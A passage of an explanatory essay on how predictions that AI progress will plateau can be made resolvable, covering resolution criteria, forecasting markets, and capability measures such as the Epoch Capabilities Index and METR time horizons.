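# How long a prediction of an AI plateau takes to resolve, and what counts as significant progress

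## Predictions that AI progress will stall, and how a prediction is settled

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and for much of that time some observers have predicted that progress would soon stop or nearly stop. Such a halt is usually called a plateau, though journalists also write of AI "hitting a wall". Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's founding figures, told The Guardian that a wall was a clear possibility, though he thought it the less likely outcome (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). In November 2026 a panel convened by Stanford University published a five-yearly review of AI, which Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered under a headline about scaling (building AI with ever more computing power and data) "running out of road". Other people expect rapid progress to continue,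 and a few on each side have bet money on the outcome. Whether the disagreement can ever be settled depends largely on how the two sides worded it at the start.

### Models, the frontier and benchmarks

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with many numerical settings, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights on examples until the function gives useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build and release a model in stages. In pre-training, they train the model on an immense body of text, images and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they prepare it for use with sample answers that people write or grade. For mathematics and programming, software can also check the model's solutions and reward the correct ones. Finally, developers connect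 the model to tools such as a web browser and release it through a website and a programming interface or, for "open-weight" models, as files anyone can download.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. New releases may leave a model that led in 2025 well behind by 2026. Few companies can afford to compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a single frontier training run at about $500 million, and that of the next generation at $1–10 billion. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, and never release others, so anyone making a prediction about "the best AI" has to state whether it covers models the public cannot use.

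Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, consists of original mathematics problems that its makers keep unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the hardest quarter would take a leading mathematician hours or days. A model's score is the share of problems it gets right. Developers run tests like this during post-training and again before release, and outside groups repeat many of them once they have access to the model.

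The American non-profit METR uses a different scale. It measures or estimates how long skilled people need to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed at a stated rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours, though the model may finish much sooner. According to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the longest 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling roughly every three months.

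Neither kind of number directly measures how useful a model is at work. A model may score well on well-defined test problems but do poorly on a long project with unclear instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". Anyone who predicts that AI will stall therefore has to choose between predicting test results and predicting something broader that is harder to observe.

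### The five parts of a prediction that can be settled

Ordinary questions about the future are often too vague to have a definite answer. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless taxi company. Expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or the first paying passenger, and those events may be months apart. Two people who predicted opposite answers could therefore both claim to be right.

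A prediction that somebody can settle has five parts:

- **a claim**, which states what will or will not happen, in defined terms;
- **a measure**, the thing one looks at to find out, such as a published score;
- **a threshold**, the reading at which the claim becomes true or false;
- **a date**, when the period ends;
- **a judge**, the person or organisation that takes the reading and rules on cases nobody foresaw.

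The written rule that combines these is called the resolution criteria. Forecasters say a prediction "resolves" when the criteria settle it.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, has long experience with such rules. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, to use regularly published figures where they can, and to plan for what happens if the publisher stops. They also borrow a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even a clairvoyant would not know what "decline" means. The guidelines suggest several narrower questions instead, one of which is whether the US will lose first place in the International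 Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies before 2050. That version has a measure (the ranking), a threshold (first place) and a date (2050), and Metaculus' administrators judge the result.

A precise question can miss part of what people want to know. A country could lose first place in the ranking and remain the strongest power in the world, or keep first place and decline in other ways. Metaculus therefore recommends asking several narrow questions instead of one. Attempts to define AI progress involve the same trade-off between precision and coverage.

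A prediction can be hard to settle even when some of its terms are precise. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product (meat grown from cells, for instance) for less than $100. The date and price were clear, but according to Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the end of 2021 what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" covered, and the parties needed an arbiter to clarify the terms and decide the bet.

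### What "AI will plateau soon" leaves out

The prediction "AI will plateau soon" is even less specific than that bet. The table compares it with one possible complete version. The numbers in the right-hand column are only illustrative.

| Part | In "AI will plateau soon" | One way to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Partly there. "AI" could be one company's chatbot or every model in the world, and "plateau" could be a full stop or a slowdown | No publicly released model will reach double the best time horizon of 2026 |
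| Measure | Missing | The 50% time horizon that METR publishes |
| Threshold | Missing | Twice the highest figure METR had published by 31 December 2026 |
| Date | "Soon", which never expires | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Missing | A person whom both sides name in advance |

When predictions of a plateau lack the parts needed to settle them, opinion shifts with each new product. Landymore writes that OpenAI's GPT-5 revived talk of AI hitting a wall when it launched in the summer of 2025, since its benchmark scores were only slightly above its predecessor's, and that Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in progress that November. Neither release settled the question, and people who believed in a wall could still say it was a little further ahead.

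The Stanford panel's review also gives no threshold or date for a stall. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the review's twelve main findings. One is that scaling is running into limits of data and computing power, which is pushing developers towards models that spend longer reasoning about each answer. Another is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and that the next five should be as surprising if that pace holds. The panel was therefore describing trouble for one method of making progress, not forecasting a general stall.

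The completed version in the table can be settled, but it relies on METR's measurements continuing to work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that progress was outpacing the tests built to measure it. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If METR ran out of tasks difficult enough to separate the best models, it might never publish a doubled figure, and the plateau prediction would appear to come true only because the tasks were too easy. Careful criteria would cover that case, perhaps by naming a second measure or cancelling the bet.

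### Why a plateau is quicker to refute than to confirm

The prediction in the table, made in December 2026, could fail within weeks if one model has a long enough time horizon. But it cannot come true before 31 December 2028, because it covers every model released in the period and the next one could still prove it false. A prediction that a breakthrough will happen by a given date can come true on any day until then, but can fail only at the deadline.

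A prediction that AI progress will stall can take much longer to confirm than to refute. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the estimates he had given after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025. He had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025. If a sceptic had predicted in August 2025 that no model would exceed 32% before 2027, that prediction would have failed in under five months. If scores had instead stayed at the roughly 25% that GPT-5 achieved, confirming it would have taken about sixteen months.

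Only a clear breakthrough settles the matter this quickly, though, and real measurements can be imprecise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published her expectations for the year. The best model then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and her median guess for the end of December was 24 hours. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. She also reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anyone who had predicted in January that the record would not double during 2026 would have been wrong by the central estimate but could have appealed to the lower bound. The resolution criteria therefore have to specify whether the central estimate or the lower bound counts.

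The threshold matters just as much over longer periods. In a scenario it contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares a possible AI stall with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. An observer in 1962 could not have known from two years of flat speeds that the levelling would last. Concorde later carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound, from 1976 to 2003. Its flights would have refuted a prediction that no airliner would ever fly much faster than 500 knots, but would hardly have affected a prediction about the speed of the typical passenger's flight.

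Each release before the deadline that fails to reach the threshold makes a plateau somewhat more probable, and a forecaster can reasonably become more confident month by month. But the prediction cannot be confirmed until the deadline, and even then it is confirmed only for the period it named. The table defines a plateau as an absence of large advances. If "plateau" instead means slower growth, one impressive model may not refute the prediction, because a change of pace shows only across several models.

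### What depends on the answer

Investors, governments and safety researchers all have to act before they know whether progress will continue. Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection that AI data centre construction will reach $2.9 trillion by 2028, and Bengio's warning that a stall could cause a financial crash because many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace. Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence can leave the public exposed. The Government Office for Science therefore asks British officials to test their policies against five scenarios for 2030. AI progress slows in two, continues in two and accelerates sharply in the fifth. A real plateau would give safety researchers more time to develop safeguards for models of a known strength,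 but a mistaken belief in one would leave them preparing for models weaker than those that arrive.

As of December 2026, measured AI performance is still improving. The top score on FrontierMath rose from under 2% at the benchmark's release in 2024 to 94% by September 2026. Todd also reports that in the same month AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, although the result still awaited formal validation when he wrote in late October. METR reported on 20 November that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Its staff rated none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed as useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A day later Naam (2026), in *The Most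 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what models can do there. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

The best-known measures show no stall, but people still disagree about what those measures capture. What would have to slow down, and by how much, before AI had reached a plateau? Who could judge that it had, and how long would they have to wait?

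## What "plateau" can mean

Someone who predicts an AI plateau may be making any of five claims. More than one can be true at once, and some can be true in a year of rapid progress.

- Full stop: capability no longer rises. Over a stated period, no new model beats the best earlier one by more than the measure's margin of error. One clearly better model refutes the claim.
- Slowdown: capability still rises, but at less than a stated share of its pace in a stated earlier period. Refuting this takes measurements across the whole period.
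- Rising costs: each gain of a given size costs more than the one before. The claim fails if the cost of a gain stays level or falls.
- Exhausted method: one way of improving AI, such as pre-training on more text, no longer produces useful gains, whatever other methods achieve. A model that improves substantially through that method alone refutes the claim.
- Ceiling: progress continues, but present methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Only AGI itself would refute this, so the claim needs a deadline and a test for AGI.

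### Stopping and slowing down

Public reports often group a full stop in AI progress with a slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats slowing and levelling off as one of three possibilities for the years to 2030, and the Government Office for Science has no separate category for a full stop. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) separate the two and put numbers on both in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD. They assume that if progress stalls, the longest software task that the best model completes in half of its attempts will level off at twice its 2025 length, or about four hours. If progress slows, they assume that each doubling of this length will take 30% longer than the one before, and that the length will reach two days by mid-2030.

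The stall scenario's figure was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026, because Cotra had put the best model at about five hours the month before. A bet on that figure alone would already be settled. But Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative, and the scenario also covers robots, memory and social skills, so one outdated figure doesn't refute all of it.

The scale matters too, because a slowdown on one scale can be a speed-up on another. The OECD projection starts from a task length of 137 minutes, which would double in seven months at the 2025 pace. Suppose it does, and the next two doublings take about nine and twelve months. Each doubling takes longer, but the three add 137, 274 and 548 minutes, or about 20, 30 and 46 minutes a month. Anyone who predicts a slowdown in time horizons therefore has to say whether "pace" means the doubling time or the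 minutes gained per month.

### Betting on a wall

On the website Manifold, people bet mostly play money on questions that other users write, and the market price serves as an estimate of probability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, created the Manifold question *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, which asks about the period up to the end of 2025. ("EOY" means end of year, and deep learning is the technique behind today's AI models.) He uses "wall" in the slowdown sense, to mean that the advance of underlying capabilities has "slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023". Economic effects do not count. He will decide the result from his own reading of consensus opinion, using a poll if necessary. In September 2024 traders put the chance of a wall at 23%.

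Mowshowitz supplied a baseline, which most talk of a wall lacks, but he did not quantify "greatly". One trader asked whether the question would resolve yes if every new model beat the last but needed far more money and work for a small gain. Another thought that steady improvement could not be a wall, but conceded when a third pointed out that the definition allows for steady improvement if it is slower.

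It is also unclear whose consensus would count. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, did not prefer it to the older GPT-4o. Yet Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 got 99.6% on problems from a high-school mathematics competition, against 42% for GPT-4o. At an 80% success rate, it could complete coding tasks that take a person 26 minutes, against 2 minutes for GPT-4o. Some experts they consulted thought such gains would go unnoticed by the many users who don't use AI for difficult mathematics or code. Users and programmers polled that month could therefore have disagreed about whether AI had plateaued.

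Another Manifold user started from an almost identical question on Twitter and wrote very different rules. The creator of *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall* plans to compare the benchmarks of the best model of 2026 with those of the best model of 2025. What counts as "significant" progress will depend on the benchmarks of the day, so the definition "cannot be provided in advance". The question will resolve to No if there has clearly been no significant progress, and otherwise to Yes. This is the reverse of what the title implies, since a lack of progress ought to mean that there was a wall. The choice of years is also odd, because strong progress in 2026 would show that any earlier wall had been temporary, but a bad 2026 might only mean that a wall had begun that year.

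The reversed rule could determine who gets paid. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest score rose from about 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026. If the creator considers that rise significant and follows the written rule, the market will resolve to Yes, which is supposed to mean that deep learning has hit a wall.

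A formula doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* (2025) resolves Yes if the best average score on five named benchmarks rises by less than 10% in a year, relative to the earlier score. But if the first average is above about 91%, even a perfect score would be an improvement of less than 10%. The creator promised to replace a benchmark only once scores on it passed 98%, so between those two levels the answer has to be Yes, however good the new model is. One trader bought Yes and remarked that the benchmarks were already saturated or close to it.

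Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* (2024) opened in May 2024 with separate forecasts for three expected models. The forecasts were 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.5% each for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2 Ultra. GPT-5 became public on 7 August 2025, the date on which a separate Metaculus question, lbiii's *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public* (2024), resolved. The plateau question closed on 31 August, which left little more than three weeks to assess GPT-5.

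Judging a named model also requires choosing what to compare it with. Yadav's *Notes and updates on GPT-5* includes both a complaint that this was the best OpenAI could do after so much time and money and a description of GPT-5 as an enormous step up from GPT-4. These are consistent if the complaint compares GPT-5 with expectations and the description compares it with the GPT-4 of March 2023. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 and the original GPT-4 about 126.

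### When each gain costs more

Lars Doucet's Manifold market, *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns*, judged progress relative to cost. He proposed plotting GPT-5's results on every available benchmark against the cost of training and running it. The market would resolve Yes if models were clearly getting more expensive faster than they were getting better, and No if the signs were ambiguous. He created a separate market for people who wanted to bet only on the size of the jump from GPT-4, regardless of cost.

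Traders then asked about scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Under these laws, each equal step in performance requires multiplying the computing power and data. Doucet replied that the market would still resolve to Yes if the laws kept their general form, and to No only if the established pattern broke. GPT-5 could therefore be a large improvement, as the scaling laws predicted, and still count as a case of diminishing returns. In May 2025 traders gave Yes a 41% chance.

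Under this definition, returns can diminish while progress is very fast. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of the computing power used to train frontier models rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, a period in which AI improved enormously. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern therefore prefers a stricter test, under which returns count as diminishing only when they fall below what known scaling laws predict. This makes a claim of diminishing returns much more informative, because it could be false even while costs rise as usual.

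The cost is hard to observe. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used to train GPT-5, and one trader suggested using the price that OpenAI charges software developers instead. GPT-4o cost $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4.5 cost $150, fifteen times as much, but LMArena users did not prefer it to GPT-4o. GPT-5 cost the same as GPT-4o and got much better results in mathematics and coding. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that a price may reflect a company's market strategy more than its costs.

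Anyone who claims that costs are rising also has to specify the level of performance they mean. The best models can keep getting more expensive even as it gets cheaper to match last year's best. According to research that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

### When one method runs out

Much of the talk about a plateau in 2024 and 2025 concerned pre-training. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This* describes how companies improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 by making the models larger and training them on more text. After GPT-4, he writes, they found that the same approach was bringing smaller gains. But from 2024, OpenAI and its competitors increasingly used reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers, to train them to work through problems step by step.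 They also gave the models more computing power to use while answering.

Even the narrower claim about pre-training is hard to establish. The usual evidence is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. Accounts from people who worked on it suggest that extra scale helped less than it had before, but Hobbs and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 still did substantially better than earlier models on a range of benchmarks. A fair test would compare models that differed only in the amount of pre-training, but companies rarely release such models because they change several things at once.

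A stall that ends when a new method restarts progress may or may not count as a plateau. In the OECD paper's stall scenario, no innovation prevents the plateau, so a restart would fall outside the scenario. Some forecasters build in an exception. A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a plateau by the end of 2025 "unless another architectural breakthrough achieves scale". Such an exception is reasonable, but without a definition of "breakthrough", a forecaster can excuse almost any failed prediction by attributing a much better model to a breakthrough.

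Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released* shows how hard it is to write that definition, which the question's description calls "fuzzy". (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-trained models behind chatbots.) Smarter models do not count, nor does the ability to take in longer documents. An advance would count if it were on the scale of a near-infinite context window, which would let a model take in almost any amount of text at once.

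The simplest solution is to make two predictions. The first would say that no model, whatever method it uses, will beat a given score by a given date. If a new method ends the stall before that date, this prediction fails, even though the stall was real while it lasted. The second would cover only one named method, so it could come true even in a year of record progress from other methods.

### Progress that stops short of general intelligence

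A prediction that AI will hit a ceiling can sound like a prediction of a plateau, even when the forecaster expects steady improvement. In the essay *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis does not say that pre-training will plateau "as such". Ruthenis expects progress to continue, with steep diminishing returns, in ways that have less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter. Ruthenis argues that none of the known ways of improving AI will lead to AGI, but that language models will become very useful tools and someone will find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s.

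Several parts of this forecast could turn out to be wrong. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over well from tasks with easily checked answers to other kinds of work, and that current methods would not produce agents able to work independently across many fields. Ruthenis also doubted that AI would solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold.

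Later events have made that exception relevant. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025. That took until September 2026, when, by Todd's account, AI also solved a Millennium Prize problem. Because the essay does not define what it would mean for mathematics to be "solved", Ruthenis could fairly say that one famous problem is not the whole of mathematics, and a critic could fairly reply that the exception was meant for just this kind of result.

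Readers of the essay also argued about what evidence should change a sceptic's mind. One complained that passing the tests Ruthenis would accept meant waiting until AGI existed. Another defended them, because researchers have often assumed that a task such as chess required general intelligence and then built a narrow program that could do it. If easier tests keep giving false alarms, the tests that remain will be close to AGI itself. That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to bet on a ceiling, because there may be no sign that the prediction is wrong until the last moment.

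A prediction of a plateau is easier to resolve if it includes a date. The title of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* includes one, but two people betting on it would still need a test for AGI. The essay discusses ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, and concludes that a high score would show only incremental progress. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has a scenario called "Plateau" that combines two claims, that AI reaches technical limits and that it settles into useful but narrow applications without becoming general. If models kept improving quickly in those narrow applications, only the second claim would be right.

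### One set of figures, five answers

An invented index starts at 100 at the end of 2020. It rises 8 points a year for three years, then 15 points a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching 154. (The change of pace resembles the one in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.) In 2026 the index rises only 8 points, to 162. Has AI reached a plateau?

| Claim | Answer at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
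| Full stop | No. The record rose by 8 points |
| Slowdown | Yes compared with 2024–2025, when it rose almost twice as fast. No compared with 2021–2023, when it rose at the same pace |
| Rising costs | Depends on spending. If developers spent $15 billion in 2025 and $16 billion in 2026, the cost per point doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion. If they spent only $6 billion in 2026, it fell to $0.75 billion |
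| Exhausted method | Unknown from the index alone. Yes for pre-training if models tested before post-training scored no better in 2026 than in 2025 |
| Ceiling | Unknown. No score on the index marks the arrival of AGI |

In the slowdown row, the answer depends on the baseline, although the figures are undisputed. Growth fell by 47% from the pace of 2024–2025 and by 26% from the average of all five earlier years (10.8 points), but it did not fall from the pace of 2021–2023. Mowshowitz's rule uses 2021–2023, so on this index the answer to his question would be No, even though growth had almost halved in a year. That answer would not help an investor who had counted on another 15 points, but it might be the right one for a historian asking whether the boom of the early 2020s was over.

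Either baseline is acceptable, but the two sides have to choose one before they know the result. Otherwise a sceptic can always compare the present with the fastest stretch on record, and an optimist can compare it with a slower one. Stating the percentage also helps. A threshold of "at least 40% below the average of 2024 and 2025" would settle the invented case at once, provided both sides accepted the index.

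### How long a pause has to last

AI progress has already paused once in a way that looked much like a full stop on this kind of measure. GPT-4 scored 126.19 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in March 2023. The first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came out at the end of February 2024 and scored 126.51. According to Epoch AI, no other model has led the index for as long as GPT-4 did. The record then rose to 153 by November 2025.

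Someone who counted six months without a new record as a plateau would have declared one in September 2023. Someone who required a full year would not have, because a new record came two weeks before the year was up. Someone who required a clear improvement would not have accepted Claude 3 Opus as the end of the pause, because its 0.32-point lead was tiny compared with the uncertainty in GPT-4's score (about 121 to 130). Each would have been right about the pause by their own rule, but none of the rules would have justified predicting that the pause would continue.

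Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* set a much shorter minimum. METR's time horizons had to take more than six months to double over a period of at least four months before 2026. One trader kept a tally of doublings based on new record-holders. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had twice the time horizon of o1, and in July and August two more models each had twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three doublings had taken less than six months, so by this count there had been no qualifying slowdown. The trader's next test was whether a new model would reach twice the 110 minutes of xAI's Grok 4 by 7 December, four months after GPT-5. Another trader asked whether the question referred to the 50% or the 80% time horizon.

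Four months is short enough that the launch dates of one or two models could decide the answer. If a company held back a finished model for a few weeks, the market could record a slowdown even though progress inside the laboratory had not slowed. A longer minimum avoids many of these false alarms but delays the answer. Mowshowitz's market is a useful compromise because it concerns a wall by the end of 2025 but leaves another year before judgement, which is long enough to tell whether a pause was only short.

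### Why sceptics and optimists choose different senses

Sceptics often prefer to talk about a ceiling because they doubt that benchmark gains measure what matters. *My AI Predictions for 2027* attributes all recent gains to better "shallow thinking" and calls language models terrible at deep thinking. Ruthenis similarly argues that scaling laws predict how well a model predicts text, not how intelligent or useful it is. On this view, scores could rise for ten more years without any progress on the main problem. Sceptics also care whether a method is exhausted, because many forecasts of AGI assumed that more pre-training would be enough, and if it isn't, those forecasts need a new argument.

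Optimists tend to count progress from every method together. In *Do confident short timelines make sense*, a discussion from July 2025, one participant says the release of o1 showed that the leading companies could innovate when their existing methods ran into diminishing returns. The same participant was persuaded that AI does not have to improve at everything, because models that keep getting better at the skills needed for AI research could help close the other gaps later. Someone with that view could accept that progress had slowed in most fields and still expect AI to advance dramatically.

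Each side also has a tactical reason to prefer its own definition. A sceptic who defines a plateau as rising training costs has already won, because those costs have risen for years, while an optimist who defines it as a complete halt in progress needs only one better model to win. A bet on a slowdown is fairer because either side could lose, but they first have to agree on a measure of progress, a baseline rate, the percentage drop that counts as a slowdown, and how long it must last.

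## Measuring the size of an advance

Betting on a slowdown means comparing one year's progress with another's, and calling an advance "significant" is also a claim about its size. Both require a scale on which the distance between two models is meaningful. Many scales can rank models without providing meaningful distances between them.

### Three kinds of scale

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla finish a race in that order. Their places, 1, 2 and 3, form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Ben may have lost to Anna by a second or by an hour. Now suppose they finished at 2:20, 2:25 and 2:40. Times of day form an interval scale, on which the sizes of gaps can be compared. Carla finished 15 minutes after Ben, and Ben finished 5 minutes after Anna, so Carla's gap was three times as large as Ben's. But dividing 2:40 by 2:20 makes no sense, because ratios require a scale with a true zero,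 called a ratio scale. Elapsed times form such a scale. If the race began at 2:00, the runners took 20, 25 and 40 minutes, so Carla took twice as long as Anna.

Claims about AI also need different types of scale. "This is the best model yet" needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress has slowed by 40%" and "GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4" compare differences in capability, so they need at least an interval scale. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale.

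A model that scores 50% on a benchmark answers twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 25%, but as a measure of ability the score is usually only ordinal, meaning that it ranks models without measuring how far apart they are. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, where a model that solves half the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third. But because the problems vary widely in difficulty, going from a third to a half could be much easier or much harder than going from a half to two-thirds.

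### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI is an attempt at a better scale, and its method comes from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It rests on one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- **score** is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1.
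- **C** is the model's capability. Each model has one value.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores on it rise as capability rises.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score 27%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Moving from 27% to 50% is therefore an advance of one unit, and moving from 50% to 88% is an advance of two. The curve flattens towards the top, so a percentage point there represents a larger advance than one near the middle. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 1.65 units, more than going from 27% to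 50%.

The flattening also makes high scores imprecise measures of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model of the index to convert a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier into a capability of 161.6 on Epoch AI's current scale, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would convert to 176, give or take 4.

The capability gain needed to raise a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope as much as its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same increase takes about 35 points. A reported gain of 60 percentage points could therefore reflect either a moderate advance or a very large one.

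The equation can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark while model Y scores 88%. Y is then two units ahead of X. Y scores only 27% on a hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is one unit above Y. If model Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is level with that benchmark and three units ahead of X.

Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program adjusted every C, D and α together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It did not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not force newer models to score higher.

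The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every C and D, or stretching the whole scale, leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper is about 24 points on the index. Dividing one score by another is therefore meaningless, because GPT-5 would be 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the index and 46% better on the paper's scale. Comparing gaps still works, because moving the zero doesn't change them and changing the unit multiplies them all by the same factor.

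A model's score also depends on the choice of data. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version, keeps the same two anchors (though it uses GPT-5 at its medium setting) but gives other models different scores. It uses a larger set of benchmarks, leaves out eight that people find easy, includes human results, and treats each "thinking effort" setting of a model as a separate model.

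### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures difficulty in human working time. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, and the set has since grown to about 230. METR averages the times of the people who complete each task, and relies on a researcher's estimate where nobody has. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

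chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with log h replacing capability and log t replacing difficulty. METR measures or estimates the difficulties directly, whereas Epoch AI infers them from the scores.

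The curve also gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a tenth when β is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ widely in how reliably they do shorter tasks.

Minutes have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. The estimate for a given model is much less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave estimates that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. METR suspects that the drop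 simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The same analysis shows that a model's headline figure, the 50% horizon, can fall when the model gets better at short tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its real failures on those tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

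METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its past figures have also changed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new task set, and in March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A bet on time horizons therefore has to specify which version of the estimates it uses.

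### One history on two scales

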